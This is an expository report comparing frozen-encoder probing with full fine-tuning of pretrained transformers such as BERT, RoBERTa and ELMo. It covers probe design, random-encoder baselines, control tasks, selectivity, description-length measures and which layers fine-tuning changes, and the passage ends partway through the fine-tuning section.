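# Frozen-encoder probing versus full fine-tuning: what the gap reveals about linguistic knowledge in pretrained transformers

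## Pretrained transformers and the two ways of testing them

A pretrained transformer is a neural network that has learned from a large body of plain text before anyone trains it for a particular use. Researchers can test what it has learned about language in two ways. They can keep the network frozen, meaning unchanged, and train a small classifier on the vectors it computes, or they can train the entire network on a linguistic task. The two methods usually give different scores. In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, Wu, Peng and Smith (2020) tested a transformer named RoBERTa on parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of sentences. It scored about 82 out of 100 with its pretrained part frozen and about 95 after full training. The gap raises the question of how much RoBERTa had learned about grammar before either test.

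The answer could be 82, the score the network reached with its weights unchanged. It could also be 95, if the extra training only brought out what was already there. Choosing between these answers, or rejecting both, requires knowing what each test does to the network.

### Tokens, layers and parameters

A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT model, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. Linguistic labels belong to words, so a task like parsing requires mapping tokens back to words, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Masked Language Models*.

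The network first looks up a vector for each token in a table. In the smaller version of BERT this vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and the feed-forward part then transforms every vector separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on how predictions form across layers, writes the process as a running sum. Leaving out some normalisation, it is

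hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ and fₗ are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward part at layer l. The vector hₗ is the token's hidden state at that layer.

Unlike the looked-up vector, a hidden state depends on the whole sentence. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) illustrates this with "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The table supplies the same vector for "dog" in both sentences, so any information in the later vectors about who did the biting must come from the layers, where attention relates the positions to one another.

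The parameters are the entries of the table and the weights inside every layer, and these numbers determine all the computations above. They are the same for every sentence, and only training changes them. In training, a loss function measures how wrong a prediction was. For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. In a gradient update, the training program moves each parameter slightly in that direction.

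### Pretraining, and the two standard sizes

BERT's pretraining is mostly a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. Of these, it replaces most with a mask symbol, swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. For each picked position, the network assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the original token's probability. The training text has no labels for nouns or subjects. If the network learns these categories, it does so because they help it predict words. In "The dogs in the yard [blank] loud", for example, a network that has linked the blank to "dogs" can give "are" a higher probability than "is".

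BERT, an encoder-only model, predicts words in the middle of a text, so it can attend to the words on both sides. A decoder-only model predicts the next token and attends only to the tokens to the left. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, treat this left-to-right form as the basis of large language models. Both kinds compute one hidden state per token per layer, so researchers can run the same two tests on either. This report therefore uses "encoder" for both, meaning the pretrained transformer without any output layer added for a task.

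BERT and related models come in two standard sizes. The base size has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the large size has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. BERT has about 110 million parameters in the base size and 340 million in the large. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, has 125 million and 355 million. RoBERTa's two sizes use the same training text, so they are useful for studying the effect of size alone. These models are small by present standards, but people still use this type for search, recommendation and filtering training data, and researchers still pretrain new ones. *UltraBERT* (2026), for example, reports encoders of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

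### What counts as linguistic knowledge

The tests measure linguistic knowledge by how well a classifier predicts labels. Linguists or trained annotators label a set of sentences, and the classifier learns from some of them and is scored on the rest. Four kinds of label are common, and they apply to single words, pairs of words or phrases, or whole sentences.

A part of speech is a word's grammatical class. For example, "brand" is a noun in the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019).

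A syntactic dependency is a grammatical link between a word and its head, the word it depends on. In "Atmosphere is always fun", another of their examples, "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" because the annotation scheme treats "fun" rather than "is" as the head. A dependency parser finds the head of every word and names the link. The scores of 82 and 95 are the percentages of words for which the parser got both right, a measure called the labelled attachment score.

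Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent, the one who pushes, and John is the one pushed. Roles often match syntax, but not always. In "John was pushed by Mary", John is the grammatical subject, but Mary is still the agent.

Acceptability is whether native speakers find a whole sentence well formed. "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. Both examples come from *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), which collected 10,657 sentences with such judgments from the linguistics literature. It left out violations of schoolbook rules, like the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, because speakers learn those from explicit teaching. Five doctoral students in linguistics also judged 200 of the sentences and agreed with the published labels 86%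 of the time on average. A score well below 100 can therefore be as good as a trained human's, so one should check how well people do before attributing a model's errors to a lack of knowledge.

### One sentence through both tests

Take "Mary pushed John" and the question of what role Mary plays. Suppose that each word is one token and that the encoder is BERT-base. The sentence goes in, and after 12 layers there is a hidden state of 768 numbers for "Mary" and another for "pushed". A head, the small output layer that someone adds for the task, joins the two into one vector of 1,536 numbers. It multiplies this by a weight matrix W that has one row per role, and turns the results into probabilities:

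p = softmax(W [h(Mary); h(pushed)])

The correct answer is "agent", so the loss is −log p(agent). W starts with arbitrary values, so the first answer is a guess. Both tests share these steps but differ in which parameters training updates to reduce the loss.

In the frozen test, only W receives gradient updates. The head is then called a probe, and its score on held-out sentences is the frozen accuracy. The encoder's parameters keep their pretrained values, so h(Mary) does not change during training, and a researcher can compute it once and store it. With ten possible roles, W has 15,360 entries, while the encoder has 110 million parameters. Frozen tests therefore take little compute. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) reports probing a 250-million-parameter encoder on a whole suite of sentence-classification tasks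 in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

In full fine-tuning, the gradient runs back from W through all twelve layers to the table of token vectors, and training updates all 110 million encoder parameters along with W. After the first update, "Mary" has a slightly different hidden state in this sentence. By the end of training, the encoder computes vectors that suit role labelling and is no longer the network that pretraining produced. The held-out score is now the fine-tuned accuracy, and the gap is this score minus the frozen accuracy.

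| Parameters | Gradient updates in the frozen test | Gradient updates in full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Table of token vectors, position vectors | no | yes |
| Attention and feed-forward weights of every layer | no | yes |
| New head | yes | yes |

Let θ be the encoder's parameters and θ₀ their values after pretraining. Probing holds θ at θ₀ and trains only W to minimise the loss. Full fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and trains W and θ together. Because it could leave θ unchanged, full fine-tuning with the same head can always fit the training sentences at least as well as the probe can. This is not guaranteed for held-out scores, but some gap in favour of fine-tuning is to be expected for almost any encoder.

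Published experiments depart from this scheme in ways that affect the scores. Tenney and colleagues probe with a small two-layer network instead of the single matrix. Wu and colleagues' fully trained parser has extra layers between the encoder and the output that their probe lacks, so the 13-point gap between 82 and 95 includes whatever those layers contribute. Griffiths and Musolesi leave the table of token vectors trainable even in the condition they call frozen. Their inputs join a question to a sentence with a separator token that never had that function in their models' pretraining, and the models could not have interpreted the format with a fixed table. They then run stricter checks, one of which trains only the separator's vector and the head.

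### What a probe has access to

A network's "knowledge" can mean what its parameters enable it to compute for any input sentence, or the information in its hidden states, which it has computed for a particular sentence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe as a function g that takes f_l(x), the model's representation of an input x at layer l, and returns a property such as a part-of-speech tag. Because g receives only hidden states, any conclusion about the parameters requires a further inference.

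That step can go wrong in either direction. A hidden state may contain the answer even though the layers did little to work it out. "Brand" is nearly always a noun, so a classifier that can recognise the word can usually name its part of speech without any context. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that a probe labelled 89% of parts of speech correctly from the looked-up vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. A score of 89 on that task is therefore poor evidence that the layers compute parts of speech.

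Conversely, the parameters may support a computation whose result is missing from the vector that the probe receives. BERT puts a special token in front of every input and, during pretraining, uses the token's final hidden state to predict whether one stretch of text follows another. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning, but they use it to judge acceptability after fine-tuning. A researcher who probed it before fine-tuning might get a low score and still not know whether the layers had encoded what is wrong with the sentence about Betsy's picture in some other vector.

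Griffiths and Musolesi define their terms with similar caution. They call information decodable when a linear probe can extract it from the frozen model. They treat the claim that the information is stored in the layers' pretrained weights as stronger, and to support it they compare the pretrained model with an untrained one of the same design.

### The simple inference

Freezing the encoder is still useful because, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick put it, this stops the encoder from rearranging its representations to suit the task. Dervishi and colleagues add that after full fine-tuning it is hard to tell how much of a good score comes from pretraining and how much from the fine-tuning itself. This suggests a simple reading of the two scores, in which high frozen accuracy reflects knowledge gained in pretraining and the gap reflects what fine-tuning added. On this reading, RoBERTa learned 82 points'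 worth of syntax from plain text and the other 13 from labelled sentences.

Griffiths and Musolesi reason that if a frozen model does well on semantic roles, pretraining encoded the information, and if it does badly, the model must learn the capability in fine-tuning. Belinkov quotes two earlier probing studies that took a low score to mean that the property is absent from the representation, or at least not there in a usable form. Wu and colleagues are more guarded. They first describe the comparison as an estimate of how far the model "already knows" the task, which concerns its parameters, and then, more precisely, as an estimate of how far its hidden states make relevant features available to the probe.

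High accuracy with a frozen encoder shows prior knowledge only if the probe found the answer in the hidden states rather than learning the task itself from the labelled examples. The gap measures what fine-tuning taught only if the information the probe missed was not anywhere in the encoder, including its parameters. Tenney, Xia and their colleagues expressed doubts about this second condition in a footnote to their 2019 study, which concedes that some information may be hard to reach without fine-tuning.

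## How a probe reads a frozen encoder, and when it learns the task itself

A probe's accuracy on a frozen encoder depends on the encoder, which of its vectors the probe receives, and how much the probe can learn from labelled examples. Two researchers can therefore get different scores from the same encoder, and a high score can result more from the probe's training than from the encoder's pretraining.

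### From a sentence to a score

To probe an encoder, a researcher runs every labelled sentence through it and stores the hidden states. BERT-base gives 13 vectors per token, one from the table and one from each of its 12 layers, so the next step is to choose among them. The simplest choice is a single layer, often the last. Edge probing, the method that Tenney and colleagues apply to BERT, instead lets the probe learn a weighted sum of all the layers. For token i it computes

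hᵢ = γ (s₀hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + s₁hᵢ⁽¹⁾ + … + s_L hᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾), with s = softmax(a)

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's vector at layer l, and layer 0 is the embedding table. The softmax turns the numbers in a into positive weights that add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training adjusts a and γ along with the probe. For the 24 layers of BERT-large, this adds only 26 numbers, so the probe can use every layer without becoming much larger.

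A label can become predictable at earlier layers than the ones with the largest weights. Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. For many tasks in BERT-large, the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. They attribute this to shallow statistics, which are available early and are enough to guess many of the examples.

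The researcher then has to turn several token vectors into one vector for whatever the label describes, a step called pooling. In edge probing, the label describes one or two stretches of text, such as "Mary" and "pushed", and the probe pools only the vectors inside them. Any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder. For a label on a whole sentence, researchers commonly use the vector of the special first token or the average of all the token vectors. With decoder-only models, they often use the last token's vector, because only that token attends to the entire text.

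The probe itself can be a single matrix. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, calculate theirs directly. They stack the hidden states of m training words into a matrix X with m rows. The labels go into a matrix Y, which has one column per label and a 1 in the column of the correct one. The weights W should bring XW close to Y without growing large, so they minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

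where λ, set to 0.01, controls the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, and therefore

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This method is ridge regression. For a new word with hidden state x, the probe predicts the label with the largest entry in xW. The formula needs no learning rate or random starting point, so the same data always give the same probe. Multilayer probes have no such formula and must be trained with gradient updates. Li and Subramani's second probe is of this kind, with a layer of 64 hidden units between input and output.

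Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out examples. Li and Subramani choose the probe's settings on one held-out portion and report its accuracy on another, so that the choice of settings does not inflate the result.

### Layer, pooling and probe type

These choices leave the encoder unchanged, but each can change frozen accuracy considerably. One of Li and Subramani's tasks is to name a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", which is mostly a matter of recognising the word. With a linear probe on BERT-base, accuracy on this task falls from 86% at the bottom of the network to 51% at the top. Their other task is to identify inflection, meaning grammatical forms such as past tense or plural. Accuracy on that task is 93% at the bottom, 98% in the middle and 95% at the top. A researcher who probed only the last layer would therefore badly underestimate what BERT-base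 encodes about word identity, but only slightly underestimate what it encodes about inflection.

Probe accuracy also depends on where within a layer the researcher reads. A hidden state is a running sum, and a layer's attention output is one term in it. Li and Subramani probed middle layers for word identity and got about 20 to 40% accuracy from the attention output alone, compared with 60 to 90% from the full hidden state.

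Pooling can even change which encoder looks best. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed the base sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model whose layers share weights. The probes had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, replaced a noun or verb with an odd one, or reversed the order of two joined clauses. Averaging over all tokens generally beat using the first token. On reversed clauses, RoBERTa did much worse than the other two with the first token but better than both with the average. Mosbach and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because RoBERTa, unlike the other two, had no sentence-level objective to push information about the whole sentence into its first token.

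They then fine-tuned the encoders on acceptability judgments and probed them again for swapped words. In the upper half of BERT, accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points when the probe read the first token's vector, but by only 1.5 when it read the average of all the token vectors. For RoBERTa, the gains were 5.4 and 1.7 points. Across their experiments, fine-tuning seldom improved accuracy more than switching from the first token to the average did without fine-tuning. Some of the knowledge that fine-tuning seems to add may therefore already have been in the other tokens' vectors.

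How much a probe's design affects its accuracy depends on the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a pretrained network from 2018 that processes text with recurrent layers instead of attention. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On finding each word's syntactic head, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0%, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. The difference between probes can be much larger in a transformer. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a decoder-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, Li and Subramani's linear probe identified 61% of words and their multilayer probe identified 90%.

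The gap between probing and fine-tuning therefore also depends on the choice of probe. Replacing the linear probe with the multilayer one on that layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B would shrink the measured gap by 29 points, even though the encoder and its fine-tuned accuracy would stay the same.

### How a probe can learn the task

A stronger probe misses less of what the encoder represents, but it can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the hidden states preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the probe would be a complete parser that takes its input from BERT. Its accuracy would then show that BERT had kept the words of the sentence, but not whether it had encoded any grammar.

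A probe much simpler than a parser can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out for parts of speech. The Penn Treebank, the corpus of parsed English that Hewitt and Liang use, has about 950,000 labelled words for training, so most common words appear many times.

Researchers have proposed three main ways to find out how much of a score comes from the probe. They can replace the encoder with an untrained one, replace the labels with arbitrary ones, or measure how difficult the task was for the probe to learn.

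### Random encoders

A random-encoder baseline applies the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe scores well on this network, that score cannot come from pretraining.

These baselines can be surprisingly high. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a version that had random weights everywhere above the word vectors. On parts of speech, the probe scored 97.8% with the trained layers and 95.7% with the random ones. On semantic roles, it scored 91.9% and 84.4%. The word vectors alone gave 91.3% on parts of speech, so even random layers helped. A random network still mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can learn to use it.

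Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, trace much of the problem to the test sets. They examined 17 commonly used edge probing datasets and counted the test items that a probe could label by looking them up in the training data. Such items make up 97% of the test set for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank and 3% for a dataset of relations between nouns.

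They then removed these items and compared BERT-base with a randomly initialised copy. With a linear probe on the last layer, BERT scored 83% on the remaining Penn Treebank words and the random copy 25%. On a corpus of web text the scores were 80% and 26%, and on semantic roles 68% and 44%. The repeated items had hidden much of the pretrained encoder's advantage, which an ordinary probe could detect once they were removed.

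With the linear probe, BERT did little or no better than its random copy on some tasks. It scored 48.4% to the copy's 49.7% at deciding whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, in a small set of difficult cases, and 64.5% to 63.1% at deciding whether two words in the Penn Treebank have a syntactic link. Both tasks depend on how two words relate, and pooling probably explains much of the difficulty. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two words, and a linear function of an average only adds up a separate score for each word, so it cannot capture whether the two fit together. A multilayer probe can, and with one BERT led by 59.9% to 49.7% on pronouns and by 86.7% to 80.1% on syntactic links.

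Studies also differ in what they randomise in a "random encoder". Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomise the word vectors too, while Voita and Titov keep ELMo's trained ones. Both use multilayer probes to predict parts of speech in OntoNotes. Voita and Titov's random baseline is 95.7%, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra's figures imply only about 80% for random BERT before they removed any test items. The models and probes differ in other ways, so the word vectors may not account for the whole difference. Still, comparing a pretrained encoder with a fully random one shows the effect of pretraining on the whole encoder, whereas a baseline that keeps trained word vectors shows only the effect on the layers above them.

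### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang keep the encoder and change the labels. For parts of speech, their control task gives each distinct word a random tag, matching the overall frequencies of the real tags, and repeats that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and it can only guess for words missing from the training data.

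For syntactic heads, the control randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: its head is the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. The probe again has to memorise a rule for each word.

Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words. At the rates Hewitt and Liang measured on ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tags 972 correctly, and the same kind of probe trained on the random tags gets 712 right, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units gets 973 real tags and 928 random ones right, for a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. The hidden layer adds one correct answer on the real task and 216 on the control, so nearly all of its extra capacity goes into memorising.

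| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Syntactic heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Syntactic heads, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced part-of-speech accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Choosing a probe is harder for syntactic heads. The more accurate probe did slightly better on the random rules than on the real syntax, so its higher score is weak evidence about ELMo. But Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that some information about syntactic trees may be present in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

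Selectivity can change how we interpret a random-encoder baseline. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network over the same word vectors. Accuracy alone suggests that the second layer had learned almost nothing relevant, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that words are harder to recognise from the trained layer, so a probe that scores about as well there must be using something else that pretraining supplied.

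The control measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, and the probe may have memorised less on the real task. A selectivity of 26 therefore does not mean that the probe read 26 points' worth of tags from the encoder and memorised the other 71. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is a stronger conclusion than the subtraction supports.

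The control also differs from real language. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in a control task. The best possible strategy for the control is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real tags. That gap made it the worst of the compared probes by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since the hidden states help by carrying the word identity that the control requires.

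Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

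### Description length

Voita and Titov measure the probe's effort together with its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the labels, that Bob has only the hidden states, and that Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, which assigns the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label of item i, the message takes

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, one at 1/8 costs three, and one at nearly 1 costs almost nothing. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message has to cover that as well. The total is the description length, and it is short only if a simple probe, or one that learns quickly, predicts the labels well.

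There are two ways to count the cost of the probe. The variational code charges for its weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures in bits how far training had to move from one to the other. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first block, the cost is

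L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θⱼ(block j+1 | its hidden states)

where θⱼ are the probe's weights after j blocks. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step. A probe that needs few examples soon makes the later blocks cheap.

On ELMo's first layer, their multilayer probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random control tags. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags, compared with roughly 5,000 without a probe. The code also removes hidden units that the probe does not need. Of the 1,000 units in each of the two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

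Description length can show that real tags are easier to learn than random ones even when accuracy suggests the opposite. On ELMo's word vectors, below the first layer, the same probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 267 kilobits to encode, compared with 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on these vectors. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

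Description length also separates trained from random encoders more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with trained layers and 95.7% with random ones, while the variational code took 209 and 273 kilobits. But for coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the result depended on which code was used. The trained second layer had a slightly longer variational code than the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits) but a shorter online code (55 against 65 kilobits).

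Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that measuring description length is necessary. They cite a standard approximation in which a model with p parameters, trained on n data points, takes about (p/2) log n bits to describe. For a simple probe and a large dataset, this number is the same whichever encoder supplies the vectors, so they see no inherent advantage in description length. The argument is strongest for linear probes. It does not fit the multilayer probes that Voita and Titov measured, which took several times more bits to describe for random tags than for real ones. Even if the bits needed to describe the probe are constant, the rest of the description length still depends on how well the hidden states predict the labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra do show that, on large datasets, removing memorisable test items can make plain accuracy informative again.

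### Selectivity in 25 models

Most of these methods were developed on ELMo and BERT, but Li and Subramani applied linear and multilayer probes, with control tasks, to 25 transformers, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, across six languages. In English, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection stays at about 90 to 100% at all depths, with selectivity mostly between 40 and 60 percentage points. Its accuracy on word identity starts at 80 to 100% and declines with depth. They summarize selectivity for word identity as near zero, though their detailed English results range from about 0 to 18 points.

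They conclude that high early accuracy on word identity mostly reflects surface correlations, but this may understate what the encoders represent. Recognising words helps a probe both on a control task and on naming a word's dictionary form. If the hidden states make words easy to recognise, both scores rise and selectivity, the difference between them, stays small. Low selectivity on this task therefore does not show that word identity is missing. The result for inflection is more informative, because a probe that only memorised arbitrary labels for words would not score 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels.

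The BERT-base results show that selectivity can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. The control scores below are Li and Subramani's accuracy figures minus their selectivity figures.

| Inflection in BERT-base, linear probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the network | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| Middle | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| Top | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 |

From the middle layers to the top, accuracy falls and selectivity rises. Selectivity rises because word identity is harder to recover from the top layer, which makes the control task harder, not because the top layer separates past tense from present any better.

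Selectivity also varies with the width of the encoder. At the bottom of the network, accuracy on inflection is 93 to 94% in BERT-base, BERT-large and Pythia-6.9B, a decoder-only model, but selectivity is 34.8, 29.2 and 1.7 respectively. A likely reason is that their hidden states have 768, 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so even a linear probe has more weights to memorise with on a wider encoder. Comparing frozen accuracy between a base and a large model therefore means comparing two probes of different capacity as well as two encoders.

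Like Hewitt and Liang, Li and Subramani found that linear probes were usually more selective than multilayer ones. In the middle of BERT-base, the multilayer probe was 0.6 points more accurate than the linear probe on inflection but 14 points less selective. The multilayer probe was more selective in some cases, including Qwen2.5-1.5B on inflection and several models on Turkish. A linear probe is a sensible default, but it can miss information that a multilayer probe finds with little memorising.

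### Held-out data from a new source

Besides memorising words, a probe may use the topic, the language or the type of text as a shortcut, if these happen to correlate with the label. Ordinary held-out data will not reveal this, because it comes from the same sources as the training data and contains the same correlations.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested this with language proficiency. They used nine collections of texts by language learners, in seven languages, labeled from beginner to advanced. They trained five types of probe to predict the writer's level from the frozen hidden states of seven embedding models, which are pretrained transformers trained further to represent a whole text as one vector. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes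 distant errors more than near ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

When training and test texts came from the same nine collections, the probes averaged 0.587. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan held out each collection in turn for testing, the average fell about 35%, to 0.379. A baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' advantage over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the hidden states had added did not transfer to a new collection.

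The collections make such shortcuts easy. In the Italian one, 775 of 806 texts belong to two neighbouring levels, so a probe can guess well just by recognising Italian. One English collection consists of 488 essays on the same prompt, almost all at intermediate level or above. Neither larger encoders nor other types of probe removed the drop. Scores on new collections also varied irregularly from layer to layer, so the best layer on familiar data was a poor guide to the best layer on unfamiliar data.

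Proficiency is a harder target than part of speech because it combines many features of a text and the collections do not all assign levels in the same way. Some of the drop may come from these rating differences. But random labels for individual words would not have exposed the problem, because the probes were using real regularities in the texts. When labels could depend on topic or source, a probe's score on a frozen encoder can count as evidence of linguistic knowledge only after the probe has been tested on texts from another source.

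## What full fine-tuning changes inside the encoder

Probing accuracy on a frozen encoder depends on both the encoder and the probe. Fine-tuned accuracy also depends on how training changes the encoder's pretrained parameters. To judge what we can infer about pretraining from fine-tuned accuracy, we therefore need to know how much the encoder changed, and where.

### One training step

In the "Mary pushed John" example, suppose there are ten possible roles and a new head W starts with small random weights. At first the head gives every role a probability of about 0.1, so the loss, −log p(agent), is about 2.3. The error δ, which is the correct answer minus the prediction, is about 0.9 for "agent" and about −0.1 for each of the other nine roles.

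In the head, the row of W for "agent" moves towards the joined vector for "Mary" and "pushed", and the other nine rows move away from it. The encoder's update starts from Wᵀδ, the change in the two hidden states that would raise the probability of "agent" fastest, given the current head. This gradient reaches each lower layer directly through the running sum and also through the attention and feed-forward parts, where it supplies a direction of change for every weight. Attention also carries part of it through the vectors for "John".

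The training program then updates all the parameters at once, usually with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a parameter rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. BERT is typically fine-tuned for three to five epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00002 to 0.00005. Mosbach and colleagues trained on about 8,600 acceptability judgments in batches of 32, for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. That makes about 800 updates, so even a parameter that moved in the same direction every time would change by only about 0.016.

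Such small steps allow an approximation. If θ stays close to θ₀, the model's output is nearly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its analysis of fine-tuning on this idea, while noting earlier evidence that real fine-tuning does not always behave this way. Where it does hold, the approximation shows how training on some sentences changes the vectors of others. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive the change in the vector h(x) for any input x after one pass of gradient descent:

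h(x) − h₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) W₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, W₀ is the initial head, and δᵢ is the error on training example xᵢ. The term Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a parameter update from xᵢ also moves the vector of x. The encoder therefore changes most when the errors are large, and mainly for inputs that resemble the training data, in directions that the initial head determines.

### Which layers change

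Full fine-tuning updates every layer, but some layers change more than others. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on dependency parsing, MNLI and SQuAD. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it finds the part of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question.

The comparison of the encoder before and after fine-tuning used 5,000 tokens. For each version, cosine similarity was computed between every pair of the tokens' hidden states at a given layer, and the two sets of similarities were then correlated. A correlation of 1 means that the layer still arranges the tokens as it did before, even if all the vectors have rotated together.

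The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task. After MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. After SQuAD, the encoder stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. After parsing, it diverged from layer 4 or 5, so most of the network had changed.

Similarity scores cannot show whether a task needs these changes. Fine-tuning on parsing also ran for 20 epochs, which might have produced deep changes that did little for accuracy. Merchant and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning with the bottom layers frozen, freezing more layers each time. MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD scores fell clearly once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores fell faster still. In another test they removed the upper layers altogether. Three layers came close to the full model on MNLI and five did on SQuAD, while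 parsing needed more.

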